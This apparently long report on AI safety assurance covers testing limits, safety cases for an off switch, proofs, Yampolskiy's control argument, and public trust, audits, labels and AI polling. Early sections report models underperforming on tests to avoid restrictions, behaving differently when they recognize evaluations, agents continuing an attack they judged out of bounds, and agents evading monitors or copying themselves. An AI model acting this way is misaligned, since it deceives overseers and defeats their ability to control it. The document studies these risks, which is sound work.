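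More trials do not help if the model can recognize a test. A restaurant whose staff recognize the inspector can pass every inspection and still have a dirty kitchen on other days. In some experiments, models did worse on tests of ability after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a study in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. Such descriptions are easy to find online, where developers collect much of their training text.

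Testing agents one at a time can also miss problems that appear when they work together. Großmann cites research in which organizations of AI agents achieved their goals more effectively but became less aligned with people's intentions.

### Understanding the design

Engineers need far less testing if they understand how a system works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts with a system that engineers know nothing about. If it has run for *n* hours without failing, the odds that it will run for another *n* hours are about even. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing without one, or about 115,000 years. This is a third of the earlier figure because even odds are a less demanding standard than 95% confidence.

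Suppose engineers have examined the design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that *n* hours without failure then justify expecting another 10*n*. The engineers also don't need to cover the system's whole life at once. If all the copies together will run for 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failure is enough to begin, and each failure-free year supports the next. Koopman, a critic of this approach, points out that the earliest users face the most risk. The method also stops working if the system or its surroundings change.

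Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can yet understand AI systems well enough for that understanding to serve as evidence of control, because the systems' behavior comes from training and developers cannot see clearly how the systems produce it. They recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers understand and can trust even if they don't understand the AI. For example, an AI model might steer a warehouse robot while a basic circuit cuts the motor whenever someone crosses a beam of light.

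Guards like this are harder to build for other tasks. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognize pedestrians, which itself requires AI. One that checks an agent's code for sabotage has to analyze what that code does. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards, each simpler than the last, ending in one that engineers can check by ordinary methods. They also note that recovering from failures and learning from them is a poor strategy when a single failure could be irreversible.

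### Incident records

Incidents are especially useful for disproving claims because they show what happens outside the test setting. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 and called it a "misalignment incident". According to Großmann, the agents recognized that no one had intended the attack but kept going. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it". Developers can no longer assume that an agent will stop once it has identified an action as out of bounds.

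A single incident shows little about how often similar incidents happen. Five failures would be alarming in 1,000 uses but much less so in a billion, and developers seldom publish the number of uses. Incident records also leave out failures that nobody noticed, including any that an AI system hid. A company that looks hard for problems and reports them may therefore seem more dangerous than one that does neither. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found too little reporting and monitoring to judge how well developers' safety practices worked, although several governments had begun to set up reporting schemes.

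Incident reports can make a technology safer even if they do not show how safe it is. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. This may work less well for AI, because retraining can change more than the fault. Bengio and colleagues warn that penalizing a model for evading oversight can teach it to evade the monitoring instead.

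### A safety case for an off switch

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into one argument. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers and claims that "operators can always stop this system." "Always" is too vague to support, so the company claims instead that operators will stop the agent within an hour of any bad payment and that it will stay off until someone restarts it. This claim applies only while the agent runs on the company's own two servers.

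| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operators notice when they need to stop it | In drills, staff caught 46 of 50 planted bad payments within an hour | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| The switch works | It worked in 3,000 trials out of 3,000 | It could still fail up to 1 time in 1,000 |
| The agent cannot interfere with the switch | The switch cuts the power through separate wiring | The agent might persuade an employee not to use it |
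| No copy keeps running elsewhere | A firewall blocks the model's files from leaving | The firewall may have an unknown flaw |
| Operators are willing to use the switch | Staff paid the suppliers by hand for a week | A longer shutdown might be too costly |

All five sub-claims have to be true, so the case is no stronger than the weakest of them. The weakest is the first, because staff missed 4 of the 50 planted payments. Even with a perfect switch, they would fail to stop the agent in time in about 8% of cases, and another million trials of the switch would not change this. A simple program that blocks payments above £10,000 a day unless a person approves them would help more, because it would limit the cost of an error nobody noticed.

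The weakest sub-claim can change even if the company's equipment stays the same. If the company replaced the model with one better at finding software flaws than the people who built the firewall, the fourth sub-claim would become doubtful. The company would then need new evidence for the same firewall.

### Criticism of AI safety cases

British nuclear operators have used safety cases since 1965, and AI researchers began to adopt them widely in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention them in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published sketches of what they might contain. Feakins and colleagues think much of this work uses the term without following the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests at the end. AI safety cases usually begin when the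 model is finished, and the argument is that it is safe because the developer found nothing wrong.

Feakins and colleagues grant that these researchers evaluate models rigorously and don't intend to rubber-stamp decisions, but warn that the approach could still become "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision someone has already made. Something like this happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. An official review found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

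The AI researcher Greenblatt objects that safety cases harm developers' thinking, and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, from the first design decisions until the system is retired. Bowen and colleagues complain that with a safety case, a developer needs only one convincing argument, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues answer that Bowen's group misunderstands the rules of Britain's Ministry of Defence, which expects checks to continue throughout a system's life.

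These replies describe good safety cases, but they do not show that AI developers will write them. A company that wants to release a model still has a reason to favor reassuring evidence. Some researchers suggest also writing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are unenthusiastic because the Ministry of Defence reviewed that idea and rejected it. Their example of an AI safety case has a sensible structure but leaves important numbers blank, such as the "X%" by which a safeguard reduces dangerous answers.

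### Putting probabilities on AI risks

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear industry's risk calculations do not carry over directly to AI. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates, and the system may fail in ways its designers never listed. The paper compares the task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

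Under one proposal, assessors trace the steps from a model's abilities to real-world harm and give each risk a rough range, typically covering a factor of ten, instead of an exact figure. They also record their evidence and assumptions so that others can see where they disagree.

These bands widen quickly when a disaster requires several failures. Suppose it requires four, each with a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, the probability of the disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. But they probably aren't independent. An AI system clever enough to fool its monitors is also more likely to get past the firewall, just as one flood can disable two generators.

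Such an assessment can show which safeguard most needs work, even if the final number is poor, but it cannot currently show that advanced AI meets a limit such as one disaster in a million years. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give reliable, measurable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviors.

### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof can cover every possible case, which no number of tests can do. Programmers have used proofs to show that certain software always does what its specification requires. One example is CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested many compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in every compiler. In CompCert, the bugs were in the parts its developers had not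 proved correct.

A similar proof could show that a payment limit always holds, or that an agent's account can never change the shutdown program. The proof would still depend on its assumptions, which might be that the hardware works correctly and that nobody gives the agent a second account. It would not show whether £10,000 was a sensible limit.

Proving things about the AI model itself is much harder. Even simple properties of a common type of neural network can take an impractically long time to check as the network grows. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem (1953) to AI. The theorem shows that no procedure, however fast the computer, can correctly determine for every program whether its behavior has a given property, such as being safe.

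A version of the argument for harmful programs goes like this:

1. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given program will ever do harm.
2. Take any harmless program and write a new one that runs it and does something harmful if it ever finishes.
3. The checker could now tell whether the original program finishes, because only then would the new one do harm.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

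The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but an engineer may still be able to prove something about one program, especially one she designed to make the proof easy. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI model, but shows that people can build provably aligned systems from parts already proved safe. It also calls for every system to have a guaranteed stopping point. A timer that cuts a computer's power after an hour would stop any program running on it, but would not undo what the program had already done or stop a copy elsewhere.

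### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks developers are trying to control superhuman AI without knowing whether anyone can. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed earlier work and found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem has a solution. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Computer scientists normally make sure that a problem is not unsolvable before they spend resources on it.
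2. Nobody has done this for the problem of controlling an AI system smarter than people.
3. The burden of proof is on those who claim that the problem is solvable.
4. Control would require people to explain, predict and verify what the system does, and there are limits to how well they can do any of these.
5. Failure could end humanity, so partial control is not enough.

He concludes that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, which still would not be safe enough. He makes the argument more briefly for general readers in *I'm an AI expert*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill.

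Yampolskiy also thinks control and safety conflict. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. The car could stop in the middle of the highway, pull onto the shoulder, or guess that the passenger needs a restroom and drive to one. It could also ignore the passenger's wishes and stop at a gym because exercise would be good for him. The passenger has less control the more the car relies on its own judgment, but a car that always obeys is only as safe as the person giving the orders.

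### Whether one system needs a general proof

The burden of proof in this argument could mean proving that a product is safe before running or selling it, or proving that a problem is solvable before working on it. Regulators already require the first kind of proof for reactors and medicines, and in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt ask the same of AI companies. This is an ordinary demand to make about a product, and most American voters seem to agree with it. The second demand is much more unusual, since people built airplanes, for example, without first proving that the machines could fly.

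Refusing to fund research on control until someone proves that control is possible would also be self-defeating, because that research is how people would find out. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who notes that even a proof that control is impossible would be useful, since it might persuade developers to cooperate to avoid building dangerous systems. The demand for proof makes more sense as an argument against funding more powerful AI, which is closer to what Yampolskiy wants. He and Hunt wrote that they would support OpenAI if it stopped developing more powerful models and put all its resources into aligning AI of limited ability.

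Some of the limits Yampolskiy describes matter less than they seem to. He argues that nobody can predict a superintelligent system's decisions without being just as intelligent. But a beginner who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still switch off the computer. Yampolskiy also writes that "restricted intelligence cannot outperform", yet chess programs beat every human player while doing nothing but playing chess. Whether a more general system could find a way around its restrictions depends partly on where it runs. Yampolskiy and Hunt point out that a superintelligent AI would exist as many copies in the cloud, so nobody would know what to unplug, but a company that runs its system on two servers does know.

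The lack of a general proof therefore does not rule out adequate evidence for one system in one setting. Yampolskiy grants that programmers can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Großmann, who also thinks alignment is unsolvable in general, accepts that these impossibility results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. But he adds that no finite number of observations can certify a system for open-ended use, which is what developers of general-purpose AI want to sell.

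Yampolskiy's point about the stakes is harder to answer. A payment agent that fails once in 10,000 tries might be acceptable because the company can recover its money or absorb the loss, but nobody could recover from human extinction. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that such a risk might require a failure rate of one in a trillion, though they call the figure speculative. If that means one failure in a trillion hours, showing it by testing alone would require a million copies to run without a failure for about 342 years. No other kind of evidence now available for advanced AI comes close to providing the assurance that testing can't.

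### What developers could show in 2026

In early 2026, the most convincing argument that people would not lose control of AI was that the systems were too weak. Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Such evidence is fairly easy to collect, but it goes out of date as models improve. The report used research published before December 2025, so it does not show what models released since then can do.

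Once a model is capable enough to cause harm, its developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent it from doing so. Many safeguards depend on monitoring, including by other AI systems that read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Großmann cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being monitored. Recent audits also found gaps in the coverage of monitoring systems already in use.

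The remaining argument is that the model would not try to escape control even if it could. To support it, researchers would need to know what produces the model's behavior. They can examine the inside of a model, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the methods for doing so require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Good behavior in tests would not prove the argument either, because a model with the goal of escaping later would also have a reason to behave well in them.

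## Whose word the public accepts

A member of the public cannot look inside an AI model to find out whether it would resist shutdown, and few people could follow the report of an engineer who had. Most can only decide whom to believe, as they do when they take a prescription or drive across a bridge. But doctors and bridge inspectors have long records and licenses they can lose, while many of the people who vouch for advanced AI are new to the job or work for its developers.

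### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that restoring public trust is the wrong aim, though politicians and companies often talk as if more trust were always better. People do well to trust those who deserve it and distrust everyone else. Trust is an attitude people take toward a person or organization, while trustworthiness is whether that trust is deserved, which for O'Neill depends on honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand.

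O'Neill also doubts that publishing more information is enough, because people need information they can judge. She suggests that organizations can give good evidence of trustworthiness by making themselves vulnerable to the people who rely on them, as a shop does when it promises refunds. An AI company could do something similar by letting an outside body delay its releases.

Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He asked 103 college students how each of 45 pieces of news would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news changed their ratings far more than good news did. The only good news that had a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe.

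Slovic attributed this partly to accidents and lies being definite events, whereas good management mostly produces uneventful days. But the students were guessing at their own reactions, and the bad news may have been more serious than the good news. In 2004, Poortinga and Pidgeon tried a similar exercise about GM food with 396 people in Britain. Bad news again had more effect overall, but many participants had opposed GM food to begin with. People with firm opinions on either side tended to interpret the news to fit those opinions, and bad news weighed more heavily only with people in the middle. If AI is similar, a clean audit would do little to win over someone who already distrusts developers.

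### Whom Americans trust about AI

Most Americans distrust AI companies and their leaders. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and 3% had a lot. The Future of Life Institute cites an April 2025 Pew survey in which 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac about their leaders, so Quinnipiac's higher total of 74% does not prove that trust has fallen.

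Bryson Gillette asked people whose guidance on AI safety they would trust most. The leading answers were university AI researchers, international bodies, nonprofit AI researchers and independent technology journalists. According to the Future of Life Institute, 69% named researchers or international bodies, but that figure combines several answers, each of which had less support. People may trust researchers partly for their independence, though many academics take money from AI companies.

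One in five people trusted nobody. The share was 35% among those who had never used AI and 26% among those who scored highest on the knowledge quiz. Opponents of continued development were also more likely than others to trust nobody, so an endorsement from anyone is unlikely to persuade many of the people a developer most needs to convince. People who scored low on the quiz trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

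People seem to want someone other than the developer to test AI systems, even if they let the industry help write the rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to test its own. These figures total more than 100%, which means many people wanted more than one tester. When asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together, but only 16% would let each company write its own.

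When people have to pick one overseer for AI, support splits. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* describes an August 2026 opt-in poll of 1,000 adults. The most popular choice, a federal agency like the FDA, got only 23%, and one in five people were not sure. Among daily AI users, 29% chose a coalition of AI companies, compared with 18% of all adults.

### Trust in other countries

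Noetel reports that 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure AI safety. Asked what stops them from using AI, 32% of respondents said they did not trust the companies that make it, and 57% cited privacy worries. Australians also had little faith that their government would act. When made to choose, 74% worried that it would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much.

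People in some other countries trust their governments much more to regulate AI, as Stanford HAI's figures showed for Singapore. When Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries in 2025, 89% of people in India trusted their government to do so, compared with 44% in the United States. The American figure was 13 points higher than Stanford HAI's, so comparing countries across different surveys can mislead.

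High trust does not necessarily reflect strict rules. Singapore's best-known AI testing program, AI Verify, is a voluntary set of tools for companies. Singaporeans may be judging their government's general record, which could be a sensible guide or could mislead them about a technology the government has never had to control. A Singaporean might accept an official's word that a model is safe, while many Americans would want to hear it from someone outside both government and industry.

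### What people say would raise their trust

According to Noetel, nine in ten Australians said they would trust AI more if there were mandatory safety tests for the most advanced systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Agreeing was easy because respondents did not have to give anything up for these safeguards.

Specialists also think most of these measures would work, which matters more for trustworthiness. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts in which 62% to 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would effectively reduce risk. The range was 70% to 91% for incident reporting and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection. Nearly all the experts thought each measure was technically feasible.

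People do not always predict well what will change their minds. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used a robo-adviser, a program that invests money for its customers, said certification was very important when choosing a financial adviser. In the paper's own experiment, certification made almost no difference.

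### Experiments with labels

In the experiment, 520 participants recruited through Prolific imagined investing an inheritance. One group had a robo-adviser that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased. A second had a robo-adviser with a mathematical proof that it would take their investment preferences into account, and a third learned nothing about their robo-adviser's quality. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. Trust hardly differed between the groups. The median participant entrusted €65,000 to the robo-adviser with the proof, compared with €50,000 in the other groups, but the researchers present this only as a pattern in the data, not an established effect.

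Participants' trust changed substantially when they then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed. A single investment is poor evidence about an adviser, since a bad adviser can get lucky. People may judge AI the same way and find a few years without incident more reassuring than an audit, although those years would reveal little about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Other researchers have found that labels do raise trust. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to rate AI systems from 0 to 100, then to rate them again after reading that the systems had earned a certification label. Trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones such as recommending music. The effects on trust and willingness to use the systems were small to medium (0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations).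 The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without a label, and participants could easily guess that the researchers expected a higher second score.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. In their largest experiment, 846 people, nearly all living in the UK, judged imaginary AI systems for tasks such as screening job applicants. The label raised trust by 0.8 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale and the intention to use the system by 0.55 points. The effect was about the same for high and low stakes. But participants without the label read that the system "has not received a certification label", which may have sounded like a criticism. The experiment therefore compared certified systems with ones explicitly described as uncertified, although real products rarely disclose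 that they lack a label.

Who issues the label also seems to matter. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which seals generally did not affect trust, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. The researchers could not assign people to trust an institution, so these participants may have been more trusting in general. When Scharowski et al. asked who should award a label, 49% of the Swiss answers were for the government, 37% for a nongovernmental organization and 5% for a company. The people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, also preferred an unbiased third party.

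This evidence is thin. The label studies used imaginary products, and participants mostly gave their opinions once, within minutes of seeing the label. None of the studies tested a real audit of an advanced model, a new law, or a label about whether people can shut a system down. They show that a label can make an unfamiliar product seem more trustworthy, at least when researchers explain what the label means, but they cannot show that an audit would persuade a skeptical public to accept advanced AI.

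### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor can examine a company's confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion, so outsiders can learn whether a claim is true without seeing the evidence themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that without such checks, customers cannot reliably tell a trustworthy system from one whose makers "merely perform responsibility". But outsiders can rely on the auditor's conclusion only to the extent that the auditor is independent and skilled.

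The most familiar problem is that auditors are paid by the companies they check. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that concealed large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and most outside testing of AI has a similar weakness. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, write that developers, or evaluators under contract to them, do most of the safety checking of the most powerful models.

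An auditor also needs enough access to find problems. An auditor who can only send questions to a finished chatbot cannot learn what went wrong during training or compare the model with a version that lacks safeguards. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for a long time before release, so an audit just before release could come too late. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies with the help of an independent review panel, but part of the panel's evidence is a questionnaire that the companies fill in.

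The freedom to publish matters because a company can otherwise hide a bad result. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR said this condition applied to no other report on its website. METR deserves credit for telling readers, but readers cannot know what the report would have included without the condition.

Few auditors can stop a release. An auditor without this power can still embarrass a company or alarm its investors, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that this gives companies a reason to improve. But a company that expects to earn billions from a model may accept some embarrassment. The citizens' board in Slovic's experiment could close the plant, which may be why it impressed the students more than any other good news. A body with that much power also needs oversight, since it could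 block a safe product out of caution or under political pressure.

### Audit arrangements in 2025 and 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way for them to comply. Companies that sign the code promise to have qualified outsiders test these models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they search for evaluators and cannot find any. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. Under the Act, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to test models itself, demand access to source code, fine developers and have a model withdrawn. Unlike drug makers, developers do not need its approval before a release.

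Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tests models before and after release. It does this under voluntary agreements and is not a regulator. In September 2025, the British government published a plan for private AI auditing that begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, rather than compulsory audits.

California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law does require developers to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. These are two of the four safeguards that Australians said would raise their trust.

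| Who does the checking | Who pays | What access it has | Whether it can publish | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators under the EU code | Usually the developer | Enough for the tests, by the developer's promise | Depends on the contract | No |
| European Commission | Taxpayers | Can demand it, including source code | Yes, except for confidential material | Not in advance, but it can have a model withdrawn |
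| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to | Yes, within its agreements | No |
| Evaluators under California's law | The developer, if it hires any | What the developer allows | The developer must disclose that it used them | No |
| METR | Mostly donors; it takes no fees from developers for evaluations | What the developer agrees to | Usually | No |

None of these arrangements meets all four criteria. The Commission comes closest, but it gained its powers only recently and cannot examine every model in depth. Most Americans want independent experts to test AI before release, but those experts mostly depend on developers for access.

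### When a label reassures too much

A label raises trust whether the audit behind it was careful or careless, because the buyer sees only the label. In de Almeida et al.'s experiments, a label made participants trust a job-screening system more, even though the system was fictional and they learned nothing about its accuracy. Some of Scharowski et al.'s interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

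Privacy seals on websites show how this can happen. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe's standards were loose, and sites that visitors had reason to distrust gained more from a seal than other sites did. The US Federal Trade Commission later found that on more than 1,000 occasions TRUSTe had failed to carry out the yearly checks it promised.

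Europe could have a similar problem with the CE mark, which a manufacturer puts on a product to declare that it meets EU rules. Scharowski et al. note that some products carry the mark without meeting the standards. The AI Act will extend the mark to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most developers of these systems will be allowed to do the assessment themselves, so a buyer could mistake the mark for proof of an outside inspection.

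People may also read more into a label than it covers. The Swiss label had criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but only 2 of 12 interviewees said "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. The label is valid for three years, with two further audits in that time, but a developer may retrain a model several times a year. Mathematical proofs may be even easier to misread. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people understood seals based on proofs least but wanted them most. The proof in the robo-adviser experiment concerned the customer's preferences, and an adviser could follow those perfectly and still lose the customer's money.

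Leaving products unlabeled is risky because people seem to give unknown products the benefit of the doubt. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light ratings. Higher ratings raised trust and the price people thought the products were worth, but products without a rating did about as well as those with a middling one. A graded label can correct this by showing a poor result, whereas with a pass-or-fail label, buyers cannot tell a product that failed from one that nobody has examined.

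A label that promises too much may also harm trust later. OwnYourAI, a website for business users of AI, summarizes research in which unreliable AI systems lost more trust if they had been certified, because people had expected more of them. This account is secondhand, but it is consistent with the damage to the Federal Aviation Administration's reputation after the 737 MAX crashes.

A label for the company's payment agent could avoid some of these problems by giving the test results instead of calling the agent "trustworthy". It could report that the off switch worked in all 3,000 trials but that staff missed 4 of 50 planted bad payments. It would also name the model version and whoever paid for the audit, and it would expire when the company changed the model. One reason not to let the seller design the label is that a label like this would probably sell fewer agents than a green seal.

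## What the public will and will not pay for

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey, Eom and colleagues found that 61% of Americans supported research involving AI, but only 47% supported federal funding for it, and 32% opposed that funding. At least 14% therefore supported the research but not federal funding for it. Industry funding was slightly more popular, with 52% in favor and 24% against.

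People seem more willing to fund science in general. Research!America's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* reports that nearly 7 in 10 Americans want Congress to spend more taxpayer money on science and technology. Research!America campaigns for research funding, and its question was different, so the two surveys are only roughly comparable. Opinion of AI has also worsened. The group has repeatedly asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about its risks to their quality of life. In 2020, about 52% chose the statement about potential and about 33% chose the one about risks. By 2026, 43% chose potential and 49% chose risks, according to Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026).

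Neither funding question named a sum, a tax or a program that would lose money to pay for AI. They measure support for the idea of funding, which is easier to give than support for a specific cost.

### Research on AI safety

Most polls on AI safety cover what companies should have to do, not what respondents would pay. The Quinnipiac University Poll told respondents that safety standards might slow AI down, but not that they might cost taxpayers anything. In the closest result on public spending, the AI Policy Institute found that 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans would authorize a federal office to test AI, but its report does not give a budget for the office. There seems to be no published survey of how much tax people would pay for research on controlling AI.

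Economists use surveys to estimate what people would pay for a public program. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, a team led by Richard Carson described a program to prevent another spill in Alaska and asked Americans whether they would vote for it if it cost their household a certain amount in extra tax. The amount ranged from $10 to $120 across respondents, and the median household was willing to pay about $30. Researchers could ask the same question about a program of independent shutdown tests. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so even $10 from each would raise $1.3 billion.

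If a survey asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, their answers would show how much they care about the cause more reliably than how much they value a given reduction in risk. In a 1992 study, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Similarly, someone who would pay $30 to halve the risk of losing control of AI might pay the same to reduce it by a tenth.

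### Subsidies, bailouts and public ownership

Questions about subsidies for AI companies are often so loaded that the answers reveal little. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) reports that 85% of voters would support a law making large technology companies, rather than taxpayers, cover the full cost of data centers. Just before answering, respondents read that data centers raise energy bills, pollute, use billions in taxpayer funding, and create few jobs. The results list no "not sure" answer. Most people probably want the companies to pay, but a fairer question would also have mentioned the tax revenue and construction work that supporters of data centers expect.

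A bailout rescues a company that would otherwise collapse. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the US government has already begun one, and lists tax credits, direct investments in AI companies and a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. Microsoft was not about to collapse, so most of this support is better described as a subsidy. The page cites no poll, and good polling on an actual rescue is hard to find. The results would depend on how the question described the alternative, since letting a company fail could also hurt people whose pensions hold its shares.

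Proposals to transfer wealth from AI companies to the public are popular. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% would make AI companies hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents could pick any of seven requests to policymakers. The most popular, at 40%, was a tax on AI companies and data centers that would pay a dividend to every American. Only 9% wanted nothing done. People have little reason to object to receiving money, so these results don't show how much of their own money they would spend on AI control. Public ownership could also make control harder, because a government that owned half of every AI company would lose money whenever its regulators delayed a model.

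### Opposition to data centers

Data centers are the part of AI spending that pollsters have studied most, partly because people can picture one near their home. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed a local data center in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant when asked a similarly worded question. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

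Other pollsters got very different totals, as the table shows.

| Survey (2026) | Oppose | Support | Neither, or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, January | 28 | 37 | 36 |
| Annenberg, February–March | 49 | 21 | 30 |
| Gallup, March | 71 | 27 | 2 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61 | 14 | 25 |
| Public First, August | 46 | 26 | 28 |

Gallup's figure for support comes from the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The pollsters' results probably differ in large part because Annenberg and Public First recorded a quarter or more of their respondents as neutral or unsure, while almost everyone in Gallup's survey took a side. The trend is therefore more informative than any single total, and it is clear in both of the repeated surveys.

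The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose 12 points in four months, the largest change on any AI question in the center's surveys. Majorities of both parties were opposed. In the Public First polls, opposition rose 18 points in seven months, although the question's wording changed from a site within three miles of home in January to one in "your community" in August.

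Pollsters disagree about who the opponents are. Annenberg found that opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and that heavy users of AI were as opposed as light users. But Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that fewer than six in ten voters under 30 were opposed and that 54% of people who use AI at least weekly were in favor. Fox surveyed voters rather than all adults, and nearly all of them took a side, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

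Some respondents only vaguely understand what they are judging. In the January poll, roughly a quarter did not know what a data center was or got its main function wrong, for example by answering that it was a place where the public can play virtual-reality games. Caltech found that some people did not realize a national ban would also stop a data center in their own county.

### The price of support

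Public First's January poll for POLITICO tested whether people would still support a local data center if it raised their energy bills. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that support halved when the question added $10 a month, or $120 a year. At $25 a month, 39% of the people who had been open to the project still supported it and 48% opposed it. At $50 a month, opposition reached almost 60%.

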